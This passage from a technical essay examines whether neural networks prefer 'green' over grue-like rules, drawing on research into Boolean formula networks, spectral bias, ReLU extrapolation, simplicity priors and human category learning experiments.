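The Lempel-Ziv measure has no direct connection to a network's weights, but *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) studies a network in which every setting of the weights corresponds to a logical formula. The network has one hidden layer, and its first-layer weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit checks one clause, such as "x₁ is 1 and x₇ is 0". A weight of 1 means the bit must be 1, a weight of −1 means it must be 0, and a weight of 0 means it can be either. The network outputs 1 if any clause is true, while a reversed version outputs 0 in that case.

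A formula's length is the total number of conditions in its clauses, which equals the number of non-zero first-layer weights. The rule x₁ has length 1. The exclusive-or of x₁ and x₇ (x₁ ⊕ x₇) needs two clauses, "x₁ and not x₇" and "x₇ and not x₁", so it has length 4. In general, the rule "an odd number of these k bits are 1", called k-parity, needs a formula of length k × 2^(k−1), which is 448 for all seven bits.

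The doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) reports the training results. The weights are discrete, so ordinary gradient descent does not apply. The main method was a random search that kept changes if they reduced the error and occasionally kept others. On random subsets of the 128 inputs, the search eventually learned parities of up to four bits, but its test accuracy on parities of six or seven bits never rose above chance. Adding weight decay, which penalises non-zero weights and therefore long formulas, improved accuracy on the simpler parities. With this penalty, the network learned single-bit rules perfectly from 64 examples and found the shortest possible formula for the parity of four bits, which has eight clauses.

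### A seven-bit version of grue

The seven-bit setting also contains pairs like green and grue. Suppose x₁ records whether a stone is green, x₇ records whether someone examined it after T, and the network is trained only on the 64 inputs where x₇ = 0. The rules x₁ and x₁ ⊕ x₇ agree on every training input and disagree on the other 64.

The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of single-bit changes to that input that change the output. It is 1 on every input for x₁, because only the first bit matters, and 2 on every input for x₁ ⊕ x₇, because changing either bit reverses the output. Both rules are simple by this measure, since a function chosen at random averages 3.5, with each of the seven changes having an even chance of altering the output. Another simple rule that fits the same training data is "x₁ or x₇", which outputs 1 for every stone examined after T.

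| Rule | Output when x₇ = 1 | Average sensitivity | Formula length | Lempel-Ziv K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₁ | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| x₁ or x₇ | always 1 | 1 | 2 | 24.5 |
| x₁ ⊕ x₇ | the opposite of x₁ | 2 | 4 | 28 |

All three measures rank x₁ ahead of x₁ ⊕ x₇. With a = 1, the difference of 7 in K makes the upper bound on the probability of x₁ 128 times the bound for x₁ ⊕ x₇. But K is too coarse for such a close comparison. The rule x₂ has a K of 28, the same as x₁ ⊕ x₇, only because of where the second bit falls in the counting order. A fully connected network with random weights treats all its inputs alike, so its prior gives x₁ and x₂ the same probability.

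We can calculate the prior directly for a formula network with 64 hidden units, the fewest that let it represent every function of seven bits. To compute x₁, every clause must require x₁ to be 1. A random clause treats each bit in one of three ways, so it meets this condition with probability 1/3. To compute x₁ ⊕ x₇, every clause must be true only when exactly one of the two bits is 1, which has probability 2/9. Over 64 clauses, the prior therefore favours x₁ over its grue-like rival by a factor of (3/2)⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹¹. The clauses must also cover every input that should get a 1, which raises the ratio slightly. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so by Bayes' rule the data leave the ratio unchanged. The reversed version of the network gives the same figures.

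A randomly chosen network that fits the data is still far more likely to compute "x₁ or x₇" than x₁. A random clause is compatible with "x₁ or x₇" with probability 5/9, which by the same calculation makes this rule more than a trillion times as likely. Almost all weight settings that fit the 64 training inputs give the same output on nearly all of the unseen ones, because each true clause can only push the output in one direction and nothing in the training data counts against clauses that require x₇ to be 1. Strong enough weight decay would change this, because x₁ has the shortest formula that fits. Comparing only green with grue can therefore make a network's preferences look more human than they are.

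This behaviour probably comes from the unusual design of the formula network. Abbe and colleagues tested more ordinary networks directly by training transformers on almost exactly this pair. They coded 16 inputs as +1 and −1, so the exclusive-or of two bits is their product, and held one of the two bits at +1 throughout training. Any fit that uses only these two bits gives weight 1 − α to the other bit alone and α to the product. On the unseen half, where the held bit is −1, it outputs 1 − 2α times the other bit. In transformers where every position can draw on every other, α was negligible, so these models extended the single-bit rule.

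The results were less uniform for transformers in which each position can draw only on earlier ones, as in most language models. Without the signals that mark each input's position, α was 0.15 or less for six of the eight tested placements of the two bits. For the other two it was 0.55 and 0.47, which makes the output on the unseen half close to zero, so these networks extended neither rule. With the position signals restored, α was never above 0.17. In the experiment that withheld only the cases where both bits were −1, random features models also showed a weaker preference for the lowest-degree fit when there were few irrelevant inputs. Overall, ordinary networks seem to favour x₁, but a change in architecture can remove the preference.

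*Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, relates the size of the error to sensitivity. If a network drops the frozen bit and keeps the lowest-degree fit, its error equals that bit's influence, which is the probability that flipping the bit changes the target's output. The influences of all the bits add up to the average sensitivity. The influence of x₇ is 0 if the target is x₁ and 1 if the target is x₁ ⊕ x₇, so the same trained network gets every input in the unseen half right for the first target and every one wrong for the second.

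The same paper gives an example where two kinds of simplicity, low degree and short description, may conflict. The first of four bits determines whether the output is the parity of bits 2 and 3 or of bits 3 and 4. If bit 2 is frozen during training, the lowest-degree fit replaces the first parity with bit 3 alone. But the original rule may have the shorter description, because it takes the parity of two neighbouring bits in both cases. A preference for short descriptions could then recover the original rule when a preference for low degree would not.

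### Why random test sets miss the difference

Most of the experiments on seven-bit functions cannot show which member of such a pair a network prefers, because they choose the training inputs at random. About half of 64 random training inputs have x₇ = 1, and x₁ and x₁ ⊕ x₇ give different outputs on each of those. If the target is x₁, then x₁ ⊕ x₇ fits all the examples only if all 64 inputs have x₇ = 0, and the chance of that is about one in 2.4 × 10³⁷. In practice, the data therefore rule out x₁ ⊕ x₇ whatever the prior. If x₇ is instead fixed at 0 in every training input, both functions fit all the examples, and the choice between them depends only on the learner's preferences.

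Mingard gives a small example of what can happen when the training inputs are not random. The target is the parity of four bits, and the training set is the first eight inputs in counting order, which all have 0 as their first bit. The shortest formula that fits ignores that bit and computes the parity of the other three, so it is wrong on all eight remaining inputs. Training on only the first four inputs leads to a rule that gets a third of the rest right, so a larger training set of this kind can reduce accuracy on the remaining inputs.

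The prior does not favor "green" over an ordinary rival concept such as "polished." Suppose x₁ records whether a stone is green, x₂ records whether it is polished, and the two are equal in every training example. In a fully connected network that treats its inputs alike, both concepts have the same prior probability. They also have the same sensitivity and formula length.

### What "simplicity" assumes

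Many researchers explain the success of large networks by a preference for simple functions, often calling it Occam's razor. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that the preference exists but argue that the explanation has a gap. The classical theorems mentioned earlier concern the simplicity of a whole class of functions, also called its capacity. If the capacity is finite and the training set is large enough, every function in the class will probably have nearly the same error rate on new cases as on the training data, whether or not the world is simple.

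Those theorems do not cover networks that can fit random labels, so researchers appeal instead to the simplicity of the single function that training finds. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for this kind of simplicity, and they suspect that the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like an established principle. They also note that a class of functions can look simple and still have infinite capacity, as the sine curves sin(αx) do with only one adjustable number, α.

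Some theorems do apply to individual functions. Suppose someone fixes a prior P before seeing any data, and the m training examples come independently from the same source as future cases. Then, with 95 per cent confidence, every function f that fits all the examples has an error rate of at most (ln(1/P(f)) + 3)/m. With 64 examples, a function that fits them all and has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 has an error rate of at most 19 per cent. For a function with a prior probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, the limit is above 100 per cent and therefore uninformative.

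Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss more elaborate bounds of this type and answer that they are only as informative as the prior. This seems right, because the theorem holds equally well for a prior that gives x₁ ⊕ x₇ a probability of one half, so simplicity plays no part in the proof. A bound is useful only if the functions that fit real data also have high prior probability, and that depends on the data. Even then, it does not help with the grue-like pair, because it covers only new cases where x₇ is 0, which both rules predict perfectly.

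Andrew Gordon Wilson's 2025 position paper, *Deep learning is not so mysterious or different*, defends the appeal to simplicity. As Sterkenburg and colleagues present his position, three ingredients are enough to reproduce good generalisation by learners that fit their data perfectly: a flexible set of functions, training that demands a close fit, and a preference for simpler functions among those that fit. In earlier work, Wilson and Pavel Izmailov had shown that not only neural networks can fit random labels and also generalise on real ones. Gaussian processes, an older statistical method with a known preference for smooth functions, do the same.

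Wilson could accept that the preference is an assumption but argue that it is well supported. Goldblum and colleagues, on whose work Wilson builds, found that the labels of real datasets are highly compressible. The experiments with ordered and chaotic networks also show that weakening the preference hurts performance when the target is simple. Together, these findings make a good empirical case for the preference on the kinds of data people usually give networks. Calling it Occam's razor does not strengthen that case, and Sterkenburg and colleagues have the stronger argument on this point.

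They consider three ways to fill the gap but endorse none. One is to hold that the world itself is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, for example, proposes as a basic principle of reasoning that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Mingard, Rees and colleagues similarly suggest that the success of networks in science must reflect something deep about the structure of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this reverses the explanation. The success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but the world's simplicity needs independent support before it can explain that success.

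Another possibility is that people create simple patterns in data when they collect and classify it. This could apply to image collections, even though the network receives only raw colour values. It applies less well to internet text, because researchers do little more than gather it.

The most modest option is to defend the preference separately for each domain. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that natural images share particular statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to find. Damien Teney and colleagues argue that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is nearly ideal for classifying images but not for some other tasks, such as learning from tabular data. The evidence favours this option, although taking it means giving up on a general principle.

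None of the three settles the choice between x₁ and x₁ ⊕ x₇, because a simple world or a simple dataset could follow either rule. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that the assumption must also include a choice of language. If someone replaced the x₁ column in the data with x₁ ⊕ x₇, the same formula network would favour the grue-like rule by the same hundred billion to one.

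## Fitting waves: the preference for low frequencies and what happens beyond the data

The seven-bit inputs were all 0s and 1s, but dates, temperatures and positions in a picture vary continuously. For functions of such inputs, researchers often measure complexity by frequency. If an input z runs from 0 to 1, the wave sin(2πkz) completes k cycles over that range, and k is its frequency. A wave with k = 1 changes slowly, whereas one with k = 50 drops from its highest value to its lowest when z changes by only 0.01. Almost any function used in practice is a sum of such waves, each with its own height. If slow waves make up most of the sum, similar inputs usually have similar outputs.

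### Slow waves first

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, built a target function from ten waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. They trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units on 200 evenly spaced samples of the target for 80,000 steps. Every 100 steps, they split the network's output into waves and compared the height of each with its height in the target. The slow waves reached their full height first, even when the target heights rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, so that fast waves accounted for most of the initial error.

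This tendency to fit slowly varying components before rapidly varying ones is called spectral bias. It also appears with real images. When Rahaman and colleagues added rapidly varying noise to the labels of handwritten digits, the network learned the true labels first and the noise later. Slowly varying noise was more harmful because the network learned it early. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) found the same bias in modern classifiers trained on large photograph collections. Frequency here means how often the label changes between similar images, not how much fine detail an image contains.

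The reason is easiest to see in very wide networks trained in very small steps. In *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) explain that the training error then splits into components that shrink independently. After t steps, component i has shrunk to about e^(−ηλᵢt) of its original size, where η is the step size. The rate λᵢ depends on how similarly the network treats the training inputs, not on their labels. In ordinary networks, λᵢ falls quickly as frequency rises. Suppose it is 1 for a low-frequency component and 0.01 for a high-frequency one. When training has removed 99 per cent of the low-frequency error, it has removed less than 5 per cent of the high-frequency error.

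The training method matters too. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) recounts a related result for simplified networks without activation functions. Ordinary gradient descent learns the strongest patterns in the data one at a time, but spectral gradient descent, an idealised version of the newer method Muon, learns them all at the same speed.

### Frequency depends on the coordinates

Whether a function varies slowly depends on how its inputs are written down. Rahaman and colleagues showed this by bending the line of inputs into a closed, flower-shaped curve and giving the network the two coordinates of each point. The target values along the curve stayed the same, but the network learned the fast waves more easily when the flower had more petals. The petals spread neighbouring points further apart in the plane, so a function that changes rapidly along the curve can change more slowly across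 the plane.

In one test, two copies of a network with different starting weights learned to classify the points on a 20-petal curve almost perfectly, but their answers differed considerably elsewhere in the plane. Spectral bias therefore did not fully determine how the network would classify points off the curve, even with the same architecture, data and input encoding.

Tancik and colleagues used the dependence on coordinates to help networks learn fine detail. They trained a network to output a pixel's colour from its position, using a quarter of an image's pixels, and tested it on the rest. Given plain positions, the network produced a blurry picture. They then replaced each position v with cos(2πb·v) and sin(2πb·v) for 256 randomly chosen frequencies b, an encoding known as Fourier features. The score rose from 19.32 to 25.57 for natural images and from 18.40 to 30.47 for images of text,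 on a scale where 10 extra points mean a tenth of the squared error. For images of text, the squared error fell to roughly one sixteenth of its value with plain positions.

The encoding works because it makes rapid variation simple for the network. If Rahaman's network had received a sine and a cosine of frequency 50 as inputs, the fastest wave in its target would have been just a weighted sum of those two inputs. Recording emeralds by grue instead of colour had the same kind of effect.

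Someone still has to choose the frequencies. If they are too low, the picture stays blurry, and if they are too high, the network fits the training pixels but makes errors between them. Tancik and colleagues tried letting gradient descent adjust the frequencies along with the weights, but the frequencies barely changed and the results did not improve.

### A switch that leaves no trace

Spectral bias might seem to explain why a network would prefer green to grue. Suppose the training stones have dates from 1990 to 2029, and T is the start of 2030. For a green stone, the grue rule's output drops from +1 to −1 at T. A step like this contains waves of arbitrarily high frequency, which networks learn slowly.

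But the step is not in the training data. The components that shrink at different rates make up the error on the training stones, which both rules label the same way. The order in which the network fits these components therefore cannot separate green from grue.

The order of fitting would matter if the switch fell within the data. If the records ran to 2050 and the labels reversed in 2030, a network should first learn a gradual change around that date and sharpen it later. If training stopped early, the network could be wrong about stones from around 2030, but with enough training it could learn the switch. But when all the stones date from before T, the network's answer for 2031 depends on how the fitted function continues past the last training date.

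### Straight lines beyond the data

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied what ReLU networks do outside their training range. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so it must eventually continue in a straight line. The researchers found that this happens almost immediately. When they fitted straight lines to the predictions along directions leading away from the origin, R² was always above 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit). They also proved that, for very wide networks with one hidden layer, the slope in any such direction approaches a constant. So these networks failed to continue quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, however well they had fitted those functions within the training range.

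A straight line cannot suddenly reverse at T, which favors green over grue. But it may still have the wrong slope and cross zero later. Suppose a network's output for green stones is 1 at the start of 2030 and then falls by 0.02 a year. It reaches zero in 2080, and from then on the network rejects green emeralds. The network would have learned a grue-like concept whose switching date came from the slope of the line and not from anyone's definition.

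Xu and colleagues proved that very wide ReLU networks learn the correct slope if the target is linear, there are enough examples, and the training data extend in every direction from the origin. The error was much larger when one input was constant throughout training or when some inputs were always negative. The emerald data don't extend in every direction because of the date, which is the input that separates green from grue. The date was constant in the two-code example, where the ReLU network gave 0.67 instead of 1, and it is negative for every training stone when measured in years from T.

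The same condition can fail with ordinary rival concepts. Xu and colleagues mention training data in which camels appear only in deserts.

### What people expect

People often continue patterns in straight lines too. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) summarise decades of experiments in which people learned to predict one number from another. People learn straight lines faster than curves, and rising lines more readily than falling ones. They find repeating patterns harder. When predicting beyond the examples, they favour rising lines that pass near zero.

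An ordinary network has no built-in preference for rising lines, because reversing the signs of its output weights turns a rising line into an equally likely falling one. Jagadish and colleagues produced this preference by training a network on about 10,000 prediction problems that a language model had written to resemble everyday ones. About 75 per cent of the problems were linear, mostly with rising lines, and only 6 per cent were periodic. The trained network learned new rising lines with an average squared error of 0.53, compared with 0.93 for falling ones. A human-like preference can therefore come from a network's training problems as well as from its architecture.

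Ordinary networks and people differ most clearly on repeating patterns. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, trained networks on part of a sine wave. Outside the training range, ReLU networks continued in a straight line and tanh networks levelled off. The paper also proves that these networks must extrapolate this way. Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015), in *The Human Kernel*, gave 40 people a short stretch of a sawtooth pattern to continue. Their answers varied, but one group continued the sawtooth.

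People continue some patterns in different ways, so there is no single human answer to compare networks with. In *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, people learned a V-shaped function on inputs from 80 to 120. Beyond that range, some extended the arms of the V, as a ReLU network should, while others continued with a zigzag. *Function estimation* describes a similar split after training on a parabola. Some people continued the curve, but others stayed close to the answer for the nearest training example, which is more like what a tanh network does.

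When Ziyin and colleagues changed the activation to x + sin²(x), the network continued the sine wave at the correct frequency, though with a slightly wrong height. It also classified photographs about as well as a ReLU network, so ordinary image tests would not have revealed how differently the two extrapolate.

### How simple is an untrained network?

Changing the activation also changes which functions a network is likely to compute before training. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave networks random weights, computed their outputs on a 64-by-64 grid of inputs, and measured the average frequency of the resulting pattern. They also measured how well the pattern compressed and how complicated a polynomial was needed to represent it. The three measures largely agreed.

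ReLU networks produced simple functions at every depth and weight size tested. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose sharply as the networks got deeper or their weights got larger. This helps to explain why tanh networks in the seven-bit experiments lost much of their preference for simple functions as their weights grew. Adding units to each layer did not affect complexity. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low, while multiplying internal signals together raised it. The researchers also built a network with no preference among frequencies. It could be trained, but it generalised too badly to be useful in practice.

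The same preferences affected what networks learned. In one task, the network received several whole numbers from 0 to 15 and had to decide whether their sum, when divided by M, left a remainder of at most M/2. With a smaller M, the answer alternates faster as the sum increases. ReLU networks could fit the training examples for M = 10, 7 and 4, but they generalised only for M = 10. Some networks with other activations generalised in all three cases after the researchers adjusted the scale of the signals entering each activation. The best scale was larger when the answer alternated faster.

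An untrained GPT-2 behaved similarly. Its random outputs became more complex with tanh or sine activations and simpler with ReLU. Some of the preference in transformers therefore seems to come from the same components.

### Learning a different preference

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, searched for the best activation for each task. They represented the activation as a line through about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network from fresh random weights while the activation stayed fixed. An outer loop then moved the points to reduce the network's error on validation examples that the inner loop had not used. They then trained new networks with the finished activation and compared them with ReLU networks.

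The search improved classification very little on four standard image datasets. When it started from ReLU, it ended at a slightly smoothed version that closely resembles GELU, an activation already common in language models. The gains were much larger when the network had to output the class as a single number (regression) and on 22 algorithmic tasks, such as modular addition.

| Task | ReLU accuracy (%) | Learned activation accuracy (%) |
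|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, regression | 76.7 | 79.7 |
| Clothing, regression | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| House numbers, regression | 42.9 | 54.1 |
| Small photographs, regression | 16.1 | 22.6 |
| 22 algorithmic tasks, average | 19.9 | 61.5 |

The last row uses one activation learned from all 22 tasks together. On addition modulo 27, networks with a learned activation also reached high accuracy about ten times faster than ReLU networks. On 16 collections of tabular data, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activations closed the gap by allowing sharper changes in the output, which suit data where, for example, Sunday differs abruptly from Monday. All of these networks were small and fully connected, so the gains may be smaller in large models with other components that affect complexity.

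The researchers also tested which of two ordinary concepts a network would rely on. Each image combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph, and during training either half was enough to predict the label. The ReLU network relied on the digit, and its accuracy was no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. One learned activation made the network rely more on the photograph, and another made it rely more on the digit. With long enough training, though, the networks still came to rely mainly on the simpler features.

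The researchers found these activations by using validation images in which only the photograph, or only the digit, predicted the label. These images provided information missing from the training set about which feature to use. The same method could presumably find an activation that favours grue if someone supplied validation stones from after T with grue labels, so it can't show which preference is right.

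### Where the usual preference came from

Sterkenburg and colleagues note that nobody designed the usual learning algorithms to favour simple functions, so the preference seems to need explaining. A plausible explanation from Teney and colleagues (2025) is that researchers arrived at ReLU and similar components by trial and error, largely while trying to do well on image tasks. If so, selection by engineers may be the special explanation that Quine's view requires for any match between networks and people.

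This selection could not have favoured green over grue directly, because the standard image tests use pictures from the same source as the training pictures. Engineers could have kept a design that extends green only because it also helped with something the tests measured, such as giving similar pictures the same label.

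## People, small networks and language models learning the same categories

Formula length, sensitivity and frequency measure how simple a function is, but none directly measures what people find natural. To compare a network's preferences with people's, researchers have to give both the same categories to learn. Many use a set that the psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins introduced in 1961. For each task in the set, the learner sorts eight objects into two groups of four.

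### Six ways to sort eight stones

The objects have three features with two possible values each. If they are gemstones, each could be green or blue, polished or rough, and large or small. There are 70 ways to choose a category of four from the eight possible stones, but many of these categories differ only in which features their rules use. "Green" and "large", for example, are both rules about a single feature. Ignoring such differences leaves six types of category.

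Shepard's team found that people learned type I most easily, followed by type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally difficult, and finally type VI. In a replication that Jagadish and colleagues describe, 40 people learned each type by sorting squares and triangles that varied in size and in the style of a line inside them. They received feedback on their answers and stopped after 32 consecutive trials without an error or after 400 trials in total.

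Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, proposed that how hard a category is to learn depends on the length of the shortest formula that defines it, counting every mention of a feature. The table gives the lengths Feldman calculated, the shortest possible lengths, and the average sensitivity, which is the average number of the three possible single-feature changes that move an object into or out of the category.

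| Type | Stones in the category | Feldman's length | Shortest length | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Green | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | Green and polished, or blue and rough | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| III | Green and large, or polished and small | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| IV | At least two of green, polished and large | 6 | 5 | 1.5 |
| V | Green, except that small rough stones must be blue | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| VI | Exactly one, or all three, of green, polished and large | 10 | 10 | 3 |

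If we replace "polished" with "examined before T" and "rough" with "examined after T", type I is green and type II is grue. People therefore learn a rule with the form of green faster than one with the form of grue, even when they see every kind of stone and someone corrects their mistakes. This is evidence about learning speed, and it doesn't show which rule people would choose if both fitted everything they had seen.

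### Feldman's law

Feldman tested the idea on 41 types of category with three or four features. The objects were drawings of amoebas whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. Each of the 215 participants saw all the members and non-members of a category together for 10 to 20 seconds, and then sorted the same amoebas one at a time. People made more mistakes when the shortest formula for the category was longer.

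Formula length and which group the experimenter called the species together explained about half of the variation in accuracy. People did better when the species was the smaller group, even though a category and its complement always have formulas of the same length. Feldman uses this to explain the old finding that "green and polished" is easier to learn than "green or polished". Both rules separate one combination of values from the other three, but only the "and" rule puts the single combination inside the category.

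An ordinary network should not show this preference. On average, it should learn a category and its complement equally fast, because it treats the two alike, just as it treats rising and falling lines alike.

Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, commented that formula length seems to measure a concept's "naturalness", at least for categories of this sort. That reading of the data is reasonable, but it takes the basic features for granted. Feldman's amoebas differed in properties that people notice at a glance. If the formulas were written in terms of grue and date instead, there would be no reason to expect their lengths to predict how people perform.

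Feldman's lengths for types III and IV are also too high. He shortened the formulas with approximate methods, and shorter equivalents exist. Type III can be written as "green and large, or polished and small", which has length 4, the same as type II. Formula length therefore does not explain why people found type II easier than type III.

Later human results also complicate Shepard's order. In a 2013 paper cited in *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning* (2014), the psychologist Kenneth Kurtz and colleagues found that type II is often no easier than type IV unless the instructions encourage people to look for rules. Average sensitivity, which puts types III and IV ahead of type II, may then fit people about as well as formula length does. Both measures still put type I first and type VI last, as people do.

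### Good bees and bad bees

*From simple to complex* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracked people and small networks as they learned the same categories. The 87 human participants had to tell good bees from bad ones. The bees differed in wing length, body pattern and number of legs, with two possibilities for each. In every task, a rule about one feature, such as "short wings are good", did better than chance but was wrong about some bees. Participants saw all eight bees in each of 48 blocks, or 384 trials, and received feedback after each trial.

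The networks had three inputs and one hidden layer of 20 ReLU units, and started with small random weights. The researchers trained them on the same categories and averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

People and networks both learned to classify the bees that fit the simple rule faster than the exceptions. In tasks where more than one single-feature rule beat chance, the researchers compared the bees that all of those rules classified correctly to all the other bees.

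The researchers also measured sensitivity during learning. They could calculate a network's sensitivity from its outputs, but for a person they first had to infer which rule the person was using. To do this, they fitted a statistical model in which each person follows one rule for a while and then switches to another. The model also helps distinguish guessing from following a complicated rule. Sensitivity rose over time in both people and networks.

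The networks' sensitivity was almost bound to rise. With small starting weights, a network gives nearly the same output for every bee, so its sensitivity starts near zero, and it must end higher if the network learns the right category. The order in which the networks learned the bees is better evidence of a similarity with people, because a network could have learned the exceptions at the same time as everything else.

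After the learning phase, participants judged bees with one feature hidden, without feedback. The researchers analysed these answers for only 20 people. All 20 had learned a category in which any of the three features gave a workable rule, and had scored above 87.5 per cent in the last five blocks.

Type IV in the table is a category of this kind, since each feature alone sorts six of the eight objects correctly. If one feature is hidden and the other two indicate different categories, the correct answer depends on the hidden one. In these cases, participants tended to follow the visible feature they had relied on while learning.

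Rubruck and colleagues do not report this test for the networks. Their results show that people and small networks learn these categories in a similar order, but not that they extend them in the same way. The training set also contained all eight bees, so there were no new combinations of features to test. Giving a network the hidden-feature test would require deciding how to encode an unknown number of legs, perhaps as a value halfway between 0 and 1, and that choice could change the answers.

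### Which logical words may a formula use?

Feldman's formulas use only "and", "or" and "not". If we add exclusive-or, meaning "exactly one of", type II becomes "exactly one of green and rough", with length 2. Type VI falls from 10 to 3, because it can be written as three features combined with two exclusive-ors. Type III still has length 4. So in this language type VI, which people find hardest, has a shorter formula than type III, which they find easier.

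So people find categories with longer formulas harder to learn in some logical languages but not in others. Many psychologists think that people represent concepts in an internal "language of thought". If they are right, the difficulty of type VI suggests that this language has no short way to express an exclusive-or.

*Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts* (Carcassi and Szymanik, 2022) examines how much the choice of operators matters when comparing such languages with networks. Four features give 16 possible objects and 65,536 possible categories. The researchers trained 25 networks on each category, more than 1.6 million in all, each with two hidden layers of 16 ReLU units. They measured how hard a category was for a network by the network's average error over all of training, so a category that networks learn quickly gets a low score.

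They then found the shortest formula for every category in 358 logical languages, each built from a different selection of nine operators. For each language, they compared the categories' ranking by formula length with their ranking by network effort. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.22 to 0.77. It was much lower for languages with exclusive-or or its negation.

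One of the languages has "not", "or" and exclusive-or, but no "and". In it, "green and polished" becomes "not (not green or not polished)", which takes four operators, while "exactly one of green and polished" takes one. In a language with "and" but no exclusive-or, "green and polished" is shorter. Changing the input code similarly reversed which of green and grue was simpler. Here the network and its input code stay the same and only the assumed language of human thought changes, so whether a network's preferences count as human-like depends partly on that assumption.

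Shepard's results give that assumption some support. Small networks and people both have trouble with exclusive-ors, so the languages that fit networks best are also the more plausible ones for people. But Carcassi and Szymanik compared networks with models of human thought and collected no human data. They also trained the networks on all 16 objects, so their results, like those from the bees, show how easily a category is learned, not how it is extended to unseen cases.

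Languages with more operators also tended to fit better, perhaps because shorter formulas leave more categories tied in length. The invariance theorem implies that differences between languages should matter less for very complex categories. Carcassi and Szymanik argue that small categories are still the important ones for psychology, because finding the shortest formula quickly becomes impractical for both people and computers as features are added.

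### Extending a rule or comparing with examples

In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) directly tested how learners extend categories to new objects by leaving one combination of features out of the training examples. They distinguished learners that apply a rule using as few features as possible from learners that compare a new object with remembered examples, or exemplars, on every feature.

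In their illustration, green objects are "daxes" and purple ones are "feps", and shape is irrelevant. After training, the learner has to classify a green circle, which it has never seen.

| Training set | Daxes | Feps | Green circle, by rule | Green circle, by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamonds | Purple circles | Either | Either |
| Zero shot | Green diamonds | Purple diamonds | Dax | Dax |
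| Partial exposure | Green diamonds | Purple diamonds and purple circles | Dax | Either |

The zero-shot training set has the same form as the emerald problem, with shape in place of date. Every training object is diamond-shaped, just as every training stone dates from before T. Partial exposure is like adding some sapphires from after T, still labelled 0, but no emeralds from after T.

These extra sapphires rule out grue, because a blue stone from 2031 is grue and would need the label 1. The rules "green" and "green and examined before T" both still fit. A learner that preferred the simplest rule would have no reason to become less confident in green. For the very wide ReLU network in the two-code example, however, adding one sapphire from after T to the same calculation lowers the output for the 2031 emerald from 0.67 to about 0.46. This happens because the new sapphire and the emerald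 have the same date, which the network treats as a similarity. The network without hidden layers still gives exactly 1.

Dasgupta and colleagues found the same effect in larger networks. In one experiment, a network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the irrelevant feature was whether a review contained the word "film". The researchers left reviews that combined one sentiment with "film" out of the training set and tested the network on them. When no training review contained the word, accuracy on the test reviews was 84 per cent. When half of the training reviews with the opposite sentiment contained it, accuracy fell to 30.1 per cent. In the cue-conflict version, where the word predicted the sentiment perfectly in training, accuracy was 19.7 per cent, so the network mostly classified the test reviews by the word.

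The team repeated the test with photographs of celebrities and six pairs of attributes, using networks of many sizes. Partial exposure always either lowered accuracy compared with the zero-shot version or did not significantly improve it. A small network trained to recognise men, with no blond men in its training set, classified 75 per cent of blond men correctly when the researchers also removed the blond women, but only 60 per cent when they kept those correctly labelled examples.

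Dasgupta and colleagues expect people to call the green circle a dax after partial exposure, but they cite evidence that people use both rules and exemplars. They tested only machines, so the comparison with people is only suggestive. The competing concepts are also ordinary ones, such as "contains the word film", rather than grue-like ones. Still, the results show that a network can extend green correctly when all its examples come from before T, then do worse after it has seen some later examples.

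### Networks that have practised on simple problems

Whether a network prefers simple explanations can also depend on its training. In another experiment, 202 people saw ten dots scattered around a hidden location on one of two shapes, and had to choose which shape the dots came from. If one shape is a point, the other is a line, and the dots are equally far from both, the point is the better guess because the line could have produced dots in many other places. People tended to choose the simpler shape in such cases, sometimes more strongly than an ideal statistician would.

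Another 201 people only had to say which shape was closer to the dots. A preference for simplicity causes errors in this version, but people showed it anyway. The researchers also trained 50 networks on each version. Networks trained to find the source of the dots acquired nearly ideal preferences for the simpler shape, while those trained to choose the closer shape acquired almost none. People seem to bring this preference to a new task, whereas these networks had it only if the task rewarded it. Simplicity here means that an explanation allows few possible results, which is different from having a short formula.

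Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, trained a network to favor short formulas. They drew 10,000 categories from an existing model of human concept learning, in which shorter formulas are more likely. They then used meta-learning, here a search for starting weights that let a network learn a new category in a few steps.

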